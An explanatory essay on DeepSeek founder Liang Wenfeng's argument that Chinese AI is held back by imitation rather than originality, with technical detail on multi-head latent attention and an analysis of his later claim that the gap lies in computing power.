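# Liang Wenfeng on original innovation and imitation in Chinese AI

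## Who is Liang Wenfeng, and what prompted his argument?

Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋, born 1985) is a Chinese engineer and entrepreneur who made his money in quantitative finance and founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in 2023. DeepSeek develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and releases most of them with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained models' numerical parameters and run them. In a July 2024 interview with Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang argued that the real gap between Chinese and American AI is between imitation and originality. He wanted Chinese companies to take up original innovation (原创式创新), the creation of new core technology. Until then, they had usually followed others, waiting for them to publish or release an advance and then reproducing it or building products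 on it. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors at a May 2026 meeting that the gap was due to computing power instead.

### From a hedge fund to DeepSeek

Liang studied at Zhejiang University, where he became convinced that AI would change the world. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu [于], 2023), he then moved into a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another until it worked in finance. High-Flyer (幻方), the fund he co-founded in 2015, trades using statistical models. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan.

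The fund also bought many chips, though Liang told Yu that quantitative investing alone would have taken only "a few cards". High-Flyer had 100 graphics processors in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and he attributed the growth mainly to curiosity about how far AI could go. He was also betting on the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. He said that when the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it became clear that the field would need a great deal of computing power to train and run models.

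High-Flyer put most of its chips into Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster built in 2021 for about a billion yuan. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-wrote, describes 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors in a cheaper version that plugs into ordinary servers. Each machine gave about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own system at 60% of the price. High-Flyer bought the chips before US export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It is less certain how many chips DeepSeek could use later.

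High-Flyer announced its research venture in April 2023 and spun it off as DeepSeek that July. The stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Liang told Yu that venture capitalists wanted products and a quick exit, so High-Flyer funded the work itself. He also told Yu that replication is cheap because a company can work from public papers and code, while research takes many experiments and so requires more chips and better people. He planned to do both. Although DeepSeek later became known for originality, its first general language model, released in November 2023, used the same architecture (internal design) as Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta.

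| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | High-Flyer spins off DeepSeek |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 |
| July 2024 | Waves publishes the interview on originality and imitation |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases a preview of V4 |
| Mid-2026 | DeepSeek takes its first outside funding, about 7 billion dollars |
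| July 2026 | The transcript of the May investor meeting circulates online |

### "From 0 to 1" and "from 1 to 10"

Many people in Chinese technology believed that Americans excel at going from 0 to 1, or inventing a technology, while Chinese excel at going from 1 to 10, or turning it into products that people use. Liang was answering this view, which Yu describes in her introduction to the 2024 interview, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. During the interview, Yu added that the internet and mobile internet years had left most people with this belief.

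In language models, the belief went with a practice that Yu described to Liang: most Chinese companies copied the current Llama architecture and went straight to applications. She gives no count, so "most" is a journalist's estimate, though Liang did not dispute it. The practice made some sense, because a new generation of models arrived every few months whatever a Chinese company did, and a company that changed the architecture itself had no example to follow and could expect to fail several times at its own expense.

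Liang conceded that using Llama's structure is reasonable for a company that wants to ship a product quickly. But DeepSeek wanted AGI and had limited resources, so it had to look for structures that got more capability out of the same chips. DeepSeek-V2 was the first result to draw wide notice, and it prompted the interview.

### What was new in DeepSeek-V2

Outside the research community, people noticed DeepSeek's price. According to ChinaTalk's translation, it was 1 yuan per million tokens (words or pieces of words), about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. Liang maintained that DeepSeek was still making a small profit because its costs had fallen.

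Two architectural changes brought them down. One was DeepSeek's version of a mixture of experts, a design that splits a model into many parts and runs only a few for each token. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion at a time. The other, more original change was multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs.

A language model writes one token at a time, and attention lets each new token draw on the earlier ones. In every layer, each token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those weights. Many units called heads do this in parallel in each layer, and in the standard design every head has its own keys and values.

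The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama-3-70B needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 gigabytes for one text of 128,000 tokens. The model's parameters need another 140 gigabytes, and a single Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. The cache also slows the model down. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chip has to fetch the stored keys and values for each new token but does little arithmetic on them, so memory speed becomes the limit.

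Engineers already addressed this problem by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads but only 8 such sets. Without sharing, the same 128,000 tokens would take about 336 gigabytes, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). But Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) note in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that sharing reduces quality somewhat.

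MLA compresses what the software stores, while each attention head keeps its own keys and values. For each token, the layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix to get one short vector, $c = W_{\text{down}}h$, and caches only this vector. Two more matrices can recover the keys and values of all heads from it: $k = W_K c$ and $v = W_V c$. The model learns all three matrices in training along with its other weights, so training determines what information the compression keeps.

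Rebuilding every key at every step would cancel much of the gain, but the software can avoid it. Comparing a query $q$ with a key means computing $q^\top (W_K c)$, which equals $(W_K^\top q)^\top c$. The software can therefore apply $W_K^\top$ to the one new query and compare the result directly with each stored vector $c$. The same method works for the values.

Models of this type mark a token's position in the text by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on that position. The rotation falls between the matrices and prevents the rearrangement. DeepSeek therefore took position out of the compressed vector and put it in a small additional key, which all the heads share and which the software stores next to the vector.

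The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* contains the settings for V3, the successor that took MLA over from V2. In that report (2024) DeepSeek lists 128 heads with 128 numbers each, a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a position key of 64. Per token and layer, then:

- standard attention stores 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers (the 2 is for keys and values);
- MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, about 1.8% as many.

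Wang and Kantarcioglu report that V2 itself stores four and a half times the size of a head, which again comes to 576 numbers if a head has 128. With two bytes per number and 61 layers, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 9 gigabytes, compared with 512 gigabytes under standard attention.

Two other percentages in circulation don't contradict this one. According to the introduction to the 2024 interview, which gives no basis for the figure, MLA cuts memory use to 5–13% of what standard attention needs. That range could come from smaller models. With V2's proportions, MLA's share of the standard cache is 2.25 divided by the number of heads, so 5–13% would fit models with roughly 17 to 45 heads. DeepSeek's headline figure for V2 was a saving of 93.3%, which leaves 6.7%. According to a blog post, *Why MLA replaced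 MHA*, DeepSeek measured this saving against its older 67-billion-parameter model. That figure compares two whole models, whereas the 1.8% compares two kinds of attention within the same model.

The 1.8% figure somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because the makers of large models had already begun to move away from full standard attention. The advantage is smaller, though still large, against models that share keys and values between heads. Zhao and colleagues put Llama-3.1 405B at 516 kilobytes per token and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 327, which are 7.3 and 4.7 times V3's figure. Sharing keys and values was itself a successful modification of attention, so an AI researcher whom Yu quotes went too far in claiming that hardly anyone had managed one since attention was invented. DeepSeek found a different way to save memory and reported that quality went up. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this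 surprising, since the compressed vector holds less information than the full keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key accounts for the improvement, but point out that DeepSeek published no experiment isolating its effect.

According to Liang, the idea came from a young researcher who had been summarising how attention designs had evolved and thought he would try to design an alternative. DeepSeek then put together a team, which took months to get the idea working.

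Yu asked Liang whether others would quickly copy MLA. Some developers did adopt it. Kimi-K3, a 2026 model from another Chinese developer, keeps the layout of a compressed vector and a separate key, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026). DeepSeek itself has since moved to new forms of attention, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2.

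### How far the records can be trusted

Liang rarely speaks in public, and most of the evidence for his views comes from two interviews and one leak.

Waves published Yu's two interviews with Liang in May 2023 and July 2024. Liang's answers are attributed to him by name, which makes them the firmest evidence of what he thought. English readers have them only in translation, so a single word is weak support for an argument. For example, the headline of the 2024 piece is "The Ultimate Tale of Chinese Tech Idealism" in ChinaTalk's version and "The Story of a More Extreme Chinese Techno-Idealism" in the version that accompanies Yu's earlier interview. Yu plainly admires Liang, and the slogan about 0 and 1 and the 5–13% figure both come from her introduction, not from him.

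The 2026 transcript needs more care. Huxiu (虎嗅网) published it in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), based on a PDF that was circulating online. According to the editors' note, speech-recognition software had produced the transcript and an AI system had tidied it up. The text doesn't mark who is speaking. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had not checked it against a recording. The editors warned that names and numbers might be wrong, and some names clearly are. One passage refers to a model called "V3.2 Flash", but DeepSeek released a V3.2 and a V4-Flash, never a model by that name. Another refers to a model called "DDCP".

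The meeting itself is better supported. Li and Wen (李 and 温, 2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that they obtained the transcript for the newspaper National Business Daily and took it to institutions that had invested in DeepSeek. The investors confirmed that the meeting took place in May and called the content genuine. The meeting ran for 3 hours and 44 minutes, with Liang speaking for about two and a half hours and then taking questions for about one. Li and Wen published condensed extracts that attribute the answers to Liang.

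The investors are unnamed and have money in the company, but they are also the people most likely to know what Liang said. Their word makes it hard to dismiss the transcript as a fabrication. It is much weaker evidence for any particular figure, since someone who remembers the gist of a talk of nearly four hours may well not notice that the transcription software got a number wrong.

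## Why did Liang say the real gap was between originality and imitation?

People in Chinese AI often said that China was one or two years behind the United States. In the 2024 interview, Liang responded that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He gave his reasons in answers to different questions, and together they form a six-step argument. The quotations are from ChinaTalk's translation.

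| Step | Liang's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies apply what others invent out of a habit from one economic period | "this isn't inevitable" | Observation, plus a causal claim about the habit's origin |
| China lived off progress that Western-led communities had made and, now that it is richer, should contribute | "Moore's Law falling out of the sky" | Observation, then a moral claim |
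| A follower who shortens the lag is still a follower | "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation" | Partly a definition, partly a forecast |
| Chinese companies lack confidence and don't know how to organise talented people | What is missing is "definitely not capital" | Causal claim |
| Chinese chip makers struggle because they have no technical community at the frontier to learn from | "only second-hand information" | Causal claim |
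| Society will value hard research once it has seen people succeed at it | "We just need some examples and a process" | Hope |

### From free riding to contribution

Liang didn't blame Chinese companies for having borrowed. He had told Yu in 2023 that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful, so it happens only once an economy is sufficiently developed. In a poor country, cost and efficiency come first. By 2024 he thought China was developed enough, since its economy and the profits of companies like ByteDance and Tencent were large by world standards. Companies were still borrowing out of habit, even though the conditions that had made it sensible were gone.

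"Isn't inevitable" is a little stronger than the Chinese, 并非是一种理所当然, which is closer to "not something to take for granted". Liang was criticising an assumption, and he used Moore's law to illustrate it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Liang used the popular version, in which people wait at home for 18 months and better hardware and software arrive. He said that China was treating the scaling law the same way. Both trends depend on engineers inventing each new generation of chips and researchers finding out how to train each larger model. According to Liang, generations of a Western-led technical community had done this work, and people in China overlooked it because they had taken no part in it.

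Liang wanted China to become a contributor "instead of freeriding". Economists worry about free riding, which means enjoying what others pay for, because nobody will supply a thing if everybody waits for someone else to do it. But American companies went on paying for AI research whatever Chinese companies did, so free riding did China little harm. Liang's claim that China should contribute is about fairness and standing, and he needed a separate argument to show that imitation also harms the imitator.

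In *The China Tech Canon*, Afra Wang describes Chinese entrepreneurs who closely study Silicon Valley's books and podcasts and want recognition as contributors to the same project. Her account suggests that Liang was voicing an ambition common among Chinese founders, though it is an essayist's impression, inferred from what these entrepreneurs read and recommend.

### What a shorter lag would change

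A company that waits for others to release an advance before reproducing it can shorten its delay from two years to six months, or to one month, but it can't release the advance first. If the leaders stop, it has nothing left to reproduce. To this extent, Liang's third step is true by definition.

Liang's forecast that China would "always" be a follower unless this changed also assumes that copying doesn't teach a company to invent. DeepSeek's own history is evidence against a strict version of that assumption. Its first general language model used Llama's architecture, and V2, with MLA, came out about six months later. Imitation seems to have been useful training for a company that always meant to go further. Liang had reason to worry about companies that had no such intention.

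Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, puts more weight on time. He told Global Times that the field's most important discoveries, such as the scaling law and ChatGPT, came from abroad because they required years of accumulated talent, algorithms and organisation. OpenAI began working on text models around 2018 and on multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, around 2021. Yan argues that the gap between China and the US is smaller in multimodal models because OpenAI has had less time to build a lead. If he is right, the head start is a cause of the gap, and patient investment can close it. But he compares only two fields, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because MiniMax sells multimodal models.

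It is also hard to say where imitation stops and originality starts. Liang called V2 "quite ordinary" among the innovations that appear in the United States every day, and said it surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo has a stricter standard. In Liberation Daily's *Mu-ming Poo*, his examples of breakthroughs are backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. He describes R1 as unusually fast development "from 1 to 100", not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1". MLA would not meet that standard either, since it improves one part of the Transformer.

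Poo adds that going from 1 to 100 may have the greater impact. This is a serious objection to ranking originality first, because a country could gain more from making an existing technology cheap and widespread than from inventing a new one. Liang's view is easier to defend if "original" covers any new core technology, however modest, that others find worth adopting. MLA counts as original by that definition, but the difference between the two countries then becomes one of degree.

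The AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu takes the demand for originality further than Liang. According to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he thinks China should depart from the American focus on language models that need huge amounts of data and computing power. It should explore several routes at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data". By that standard, DeepSeek was still following in 2024, because it had accepted large language models and the scaling law as the way forward and was looking for better ways to build such models.

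### Confidence and the organisation of talent

Liang said that when ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large companies thought the gap was too big and decided to make applications. He thought innovation depended first on believing that it was possible, and he found that belief more often in young people. No one on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Most were new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, or people a few years out of university. He conceded that the field's 50 best researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

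In the 2023 interview, Liang had told Yu that an innovative company should manage and intervene as little as possible, and High-Flyer set no numerical performance targets. He said it hired for ability over experience because experienced people tend to use the answer they already know, while newcomers keep trying until they find one that fits. He gave the example of High-Flyer's two main salespeople, one of whom had worked in the machinery trade while the other had written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year, when a company with ordinary sales targets might well have dismissed them, but began to get results in their second.

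DeepSeek applied the same approach to research. Anyone could use chips in the training cluster without approval and ask colleagues to join, and management moved resources to an idea once it showed promise. DeepSeek developed MLA this way. In the copy of the unconfirmed 2026 transcript on Gelonghui, a Chinese finance site, Liang says that assigned work should take up no more than half an employee's time.

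DeepSeek's results show that a young, locally trained team can do original work, but they don't prove that the management style was the cause. DeepSeek also had an unusually large stock of chips and a rich owner that didn't demand quick profits, and it could not have given researchers free use of a cluster without the money to buy one. In January 2025 the investment firm Shixiang held a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors, and ChinaTalk translated a summary. Participants called culture DeepSeek's core advantage, but they also thought that a research culture lasts only with a strong business behind it, which in DeepSeek's case was quantitative trading.

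This weakens Liang's claim that the problem was "definitely not capital". The profits of ByteDance and Tencent show that China had money, but not that a start-up could get any of it for research. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI*, Lu Zhiwu, a professor who advises an AI start-up, complained that investors kept asking how he would turn a profit and outdo the technology giants. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the model developer 01.AI, spoke of chip limits and financing difficulties in Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). His company had stopped pursuing very large models, and part of its team had moved to Alibaba. In 2023, Liang himself had found venture capitalists unwilling to fund research.

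Liang could answer that such investors had the money but lacked the confidence to spend it on research. That would defend his claim about the country as a whole, but it would do little to help a founder who can't pay for chips. He also argued that more investment doesn't produce more innovation, because otherwise the big companies would already be responsible for all innovation. This shows that money isn't enough, but a laboratory could still need it.

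Liang thought Chinese AI needed advanced chips as well as confidence. Asked in the same interview whether DeepSeek planned to raise funds, he said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. The two explanations are compatible, because a lack of confidence can keep rich companies from attempting original research, and a lack of chips limits the companies that do attempt it.

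### Nvidia and second-hand information

Liang's remarks on Nvidia give a more practical reason for having someone at the frontier. He attributed its lead to the whole Western technical community and industry, whose members can see the next generation of technology coming and "have a roadmap in hand". A chip takes years to develop, so its designers have to guess what calculations AI models will need by the time it goes on sale. The people working on the next models are best placed to tell them. Designers start late if they learn of a new architecture only when a foreign laboratory publishes it.

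Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, adds to its advantage because it includes a very large collection of ready-made routines for the calculations that AI models use. Participants in the January 2025 meeting said that Huawei and other Chinese chip makers had made progress by concentrating on the most common routines. Latecomers can make a lot of progress by copying these because they are already known. Copying is less useful when a new kind of model needs a routine that nobody has written yet, and a Chinese laboratory working on new architectures could help in such cases.

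This is a plausible account of one obstacle, but it leaves out manufacturing. A chip maker may know what the next models need and still be unable to produce enough chips. In the 2026 transcript, Liang describes joint work with Huawei and a programming language, TileLang, meant to free developers from Nvidia's software, and he names production capacity as the remaining problem. The lesson of V2 also may not apply to chips. In a note on the 2024 translation, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk points out that a sharp, hungry person in their twenties can advance the frontier in algorithms, while chip fabrication takes years of experience.

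### Publishing and the risk of copying

China can contribute only if others can use what it makes. Keeping an attention design secret might earn DeepSeek money, but it would add nothing to the shared technology that Liang said China had drawn on for thirty years. Publishing a paper lets other laboratories rebuild the design, and releasing the weights lets people who could never afford to train such a model run and adapt it. Liang hoped that DeepSeek would supply the basic models while other companies built products on them, and he thought it more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first than to close the models. This would be a smaller version of the kind of community he credited with Nvidia's success.

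He also had personal and commercial reasons. He said researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and a company that gives things away earns respect and attracts talented people. He even said DeepSeek lost nothing through open source and publishing.

Yu objected that competitors would quickly copy MLA, and asked what would then protect the company. Liang replied that secrecy offers only temporary protection against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI's closed models couldn't stop others from catching up. DeepSeek's protection was its team, which built up know-how and a culture of innovation as it worked, so copying one design wouldn't give a competitor the ability to produce the next.

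Events so far support this reply. Others adopted MLA, but DeepSeek has since moved on to newer designs. Still, no one can say how much DeepSeek would have earned by keeping MLA to itself, and relying on a team is risky because its members can leave. The participants in the January 2025 meeting thought a rival was unlikely to break DeepSeek's advantage by hiring away one person, but they weren't sure. In the 2026 transcript, Liang calls keeping the team together the company's only core interest.

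### The case for following

Liang's answer about copying supports his opponents' case in one respect. If secrecy can't keep others from catching up with OpenAI, then imitation works, and a Chinese company may do better to let Americans pay for the research.

Zhu Xiaohu (also known as Allen Zhu), a managing partner at the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, was the best-known advocate of quick commercial returns. In early 2024 the South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that he believed in "applications and those that can commercialise immediately". He had not invested in Chinese language-model companies in 2023 and attributed other investors' bets to a fear of missing out. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, lent some support to Zhu's emphasis on applications by complaining that there were too few of them for China's more than 200 language models. *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor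 reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024) reported a similar warning from Lee about unprofitable AI companies.

Liang called Zhu's position logically consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He said the most profitable American companies were high-technology companies that had spent a long time building their foundations. This argument is weak because it leaves out the companies that did years of research and then failed. Liang's own forecast for Chinese start-ups was close to Zhu's. He expected two or three of DeepSeek's six main rivals to survive.

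A year later, in TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*, Zhu still urges start-ups to avoid training foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. But he also dismisses many applications as thin wrappers around someone else's model, and says lasting value comes from things like proprietary hardware, specialised data and deep integration into customers' work. So he, too, thinks a company needs something others can't easily copy, though he doesn't expect a start-up to find it in basic research.

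Participants in the January 2025 meeting estimated that followers need about a tenth of the computing power that leaders do. They gave no calculation, but a leader doesn't know which ideas will work, so it also uses computing power on ideas that fail. A follower knows the goal is reachable, can check its progress against what the leader has shown, and uses computing power mostly on the version that worked. If nine ideas in ten fail and all take the same computing power to test, the leader runs ten experiments and the follower runs one. The participants added that the next advance might never come without the leaders' spending, which is a reason for some company to lead but not for any particular company to do it.

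Liang admitted to Yu in 2023 that DeepSeek's research probably couldn't be justified on business grounds. The benefits he described in 2024 would go largely to others: chip makers would get earlier information, application companies would get cheap models, and the country would get more trained researchers. Economists call these external benefits, and companies usually do too little of the work that produces them, however confident they are. DeepSeek could do this work because High-Flyer was willing to fund it out of curiosity, but most companies have no such backer.

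His last step addresses this problem by offering researchers a different reward. Once people who do hard research achieve "fame and fortune", he said, the common view will change and more people will follow them. As evidence, he recalled his childhood in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught in a primary school. In the 1990s, people could make so much money that parents came to the house and said studying was useless, but a generation later they had changed their minds.

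By his own account, though, they changed their minds because money had become harder to make, not because they had seen scholars do well. He made the same point about business, saying that people who realise their quick profits came from lucky timing will be more willing to do real innovation. So the story supports the idea that a slowing economy pushes people towards research, which is not the mechanism he hoped for. China also already had at least one famous example of successful innovation in the drone maker DJI. Yu mentions that a friend, who went on to found DJI, once tried to recruit Liang to a team building flying machines in Shenzhen, an idea people around them thought was nonsense. DJI's success had not been enough to give China's language-model companies the confidence that Liang found missing in 2024.

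## Is China held back by imitation or by a shortage of computing power?

In May 2026, Liang told DeepSeek's investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" (Zhang's translation, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). He meant chips and the money to buy them. According to the transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, he thought this one shortage could explain all the other differences people noticed, whether in talent, models or applications.

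### The compute account

Talent is the hardest of these to explain by a shortage of chips. *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* (Tencent Tech [腾讯科技], 2026), which sorts Liang's remarks by topic, reports that he saw almost no difference in ability between Chinese and American researchers, because many on both sides are Chinese and which of them go abroad is more or less a matter of chance. He granted that American researchers were ahead overall but attributed their lead to practice, since researchers improve by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If he is right, a Chinese researcher who moves to a laboratory with more chips should soon match the people already there.

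The shortage also limits the size of Chinese models. Liang estimated that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. To train a model of the larger size, DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting any chips for research. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He thought a company in this position could, with difficulty, complete one very large training run, but not the many smaller experiments needed to learn how to do it well.

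Liang attributed the shortage to China being unable to buy the chips it wants and investing less capital than the United States. DeepSeek was limited more by the supply of chips than by money. It was raising more than 50 billion yuan, and Liang said his purchasing department would do superbly to spend 20 billion of that within the year. In the English version of the questions and answers by Momentum Works, a business research company, he also complained that China has far too many developers of foundation models, each with a small share of the resources, while the United States has perhaps three. That is partly a problem of organisation, because if some developers merged or gave up, the rest could train larger models with the chips China already has.

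Two of his other answers suggest that compute doesn't explain everything. When an investor asked about the later stages of training, Liang said the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data, the examples that skilled people write or grade for a model to learn from. Elsewhere in the meeting he blamed the cost of such data, but here he said that neither money nor chips limited progress. He said the Americans had started earlier, and Chinese companies had been working on it for only about half a year. In 2024 he had criticised this kind of delay, which comes from following others.

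The other answer concerned continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as a new employee does. Liang considered it the next big step towards AGI. He said that research on it needs ideas but very few chips. People at DeepSeek call it a lucky dip that anyone can try. A company still needs chips to test whether a promising idea works in a large model, but on this account the shortage does little to stop it from having the idea.

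### Had Liang changed his mind?

In 2024, Liang estimated that Chinese developers might need four times the compute. He thought the best Chinese work might need twice as much because of weaker model structure and training, and twice as much again because it learned less from its data. He offered no measurements. If he was right, a Chinese company with as many chips as an American rival would have matched only what the rival could do with a quarter of them.

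By 2026 Liang was describing nearly the reverse. He said DeepSeek was behind the leading American companies but got its results with about a twentieth of their compute. If that is even roughly true, DeepSeek had fixed the weakness in its methods, and the remaining obstacle was the shortage of chips, which Liang had already complained about in 2024. The leaders had also moved on to models that DeepSeek lacked the resources to train. The change in Liang's account therefore largely reflected a change in the obstacle itself.

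Liang had changed his mind about money by 2026. In 2024 he said that what China lacked was "definitely not capital", and he had no plans to raise any. In 2026 he gave low investment as one of the two reasons for the compute gap. But he was talking to investors whose money he meant to spend on chips, so he had a strong reason to tell them that chips were the bottleneck.

Liang's view of the team's importance had hardly changed. He told the same investors that as long as the team stayed together, other shortages might delay AGI by six months or a year but would not prevent it. A shortage of compute would therefore slow DeepSeek but not stop it unless the team broke up. This position is much closer to the 2024 interview than the headlines about resources suggest.

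When Liang said at the meeting that "we have no model to imitate", he was talking about management, so the remark is not evidence of whether DeepSeek's technology is original. An investor had asked whether Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, was a precedent for how DeepSeek is organised. Liang replied that DeepSeek had made each choice based on its own circumstances and that, unlike Bell Labs, it has to earn a living.

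Others in Chinese AI have treated chips and research habits as separate problems. In a discussion ChinaTalk translated as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of Tencent says his first key point is whether China can make a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The participants also discuss what it would take for Chinese researchers to make riskier bets.

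### How much of the saving comes from being late

The one-twentieth figure needs a date, because a given level of ability takes fewer resources to reach each year. But Liang gave several estimates of the lag in a single answer: 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, two years "to put it simply", and one to two years. Zhang settled on 12 to 18 months, a fair middle estimate, but Liang seems to have been thinking aloud.

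Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is close to a threefold fall each year. If the compute falls by a factor of $g$ a year, a company that arrives $L$ years late needs only $1/g^L$ of what the leader needed. DeepSeek's total saving is twentyfold, so the part that lateness doesn't explain is $20/g^L$. With $g = 3$:

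| Lag | Saving from being late | Saving left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 11.5 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 24 months | 9 times | 2.2 times |

A lag of 18 months explains a factor of about five out of the twenty. The remaining factor of about four could be DeepSeek's own efficiency. This estimate is rough even if Liang's numbers are right. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which would leave a factor of between 1.7 and 8 at the same lag. Their data also end before reasoning models like R1.

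The factor of four could give DeepSeek too much credit. If followers need only a tenth of the leaders' compute, as participants in the January 2025 meeting guessed, that leaves a factor of two. But the calculation can also understate DeepSeek's contribution, because DeepSeek is partly responsible for the yearly fall in cost. When other laboratories use MLA, their savings count as general progress.

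Liang openly told the investors that being late helps, because it gives a company more time and lets it find cleverer methods. He aimed to cut the lag to six months or even three while using "a fraction" of American compute. The Chinese phrase (几分之一) suggests a good deal more than a twentieth. A larger share makes sense, since a company that arrives sooner has less of other people's progress to draw on. He thought DeepSeek might overtake the Americans in a few chosen areas, but not in every area while they had ten times the compute or more.

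### What outsiders measure

Most outside estimates of the lag are shorter than Liang's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. By this measure Moonshot, rather than DeepSeek, had already reached Liang's target of three months. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi had ranked above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in October.

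The size of the lag depends a good deal on the test. On the general index of ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of 4 months since January 2026. In October 2026, the group estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The lag on those tests is close to the lower end of Liang's 12 to 18 months.

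Some of the remaining difference comes from which models Liang was comparing. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and he said the gap was especially large against a big model that had not been publicly released. He was also speaking in May, before Kimi K3.1 Pro existed.

DeepSeek has been closer to the front than it was in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5. GPT-4o was then about seven months old. Across open models generally, the gap was at its smallest around the release of R1 a month later, according to *How far behind are open models?*

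There is little doubt that China is short of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two data centers and doesn't directly measure DeepSeek's computing power, but it fits Liang's view that China is short of compute by an order of magnitude.

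It is much less clear that compute explains "all" the differences. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud computing companies, faces no export controls at home, yet Raschka puts its best open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's. Kimi also outranked Muse Wonder, a new Meta model. Either company may have had reasons to hold back or to use its chips for other things, but if compute alone explained the gaps, Moonshot should not be ahead of them.

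None of these lags shows whether the models are original. A company can be three months behind whether it copies others well or invents its own methods but has too few chips to use them fully.

### Distillation and R1

The most serious charge of imitation concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, restrict its use to build competitors in their terms of use. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

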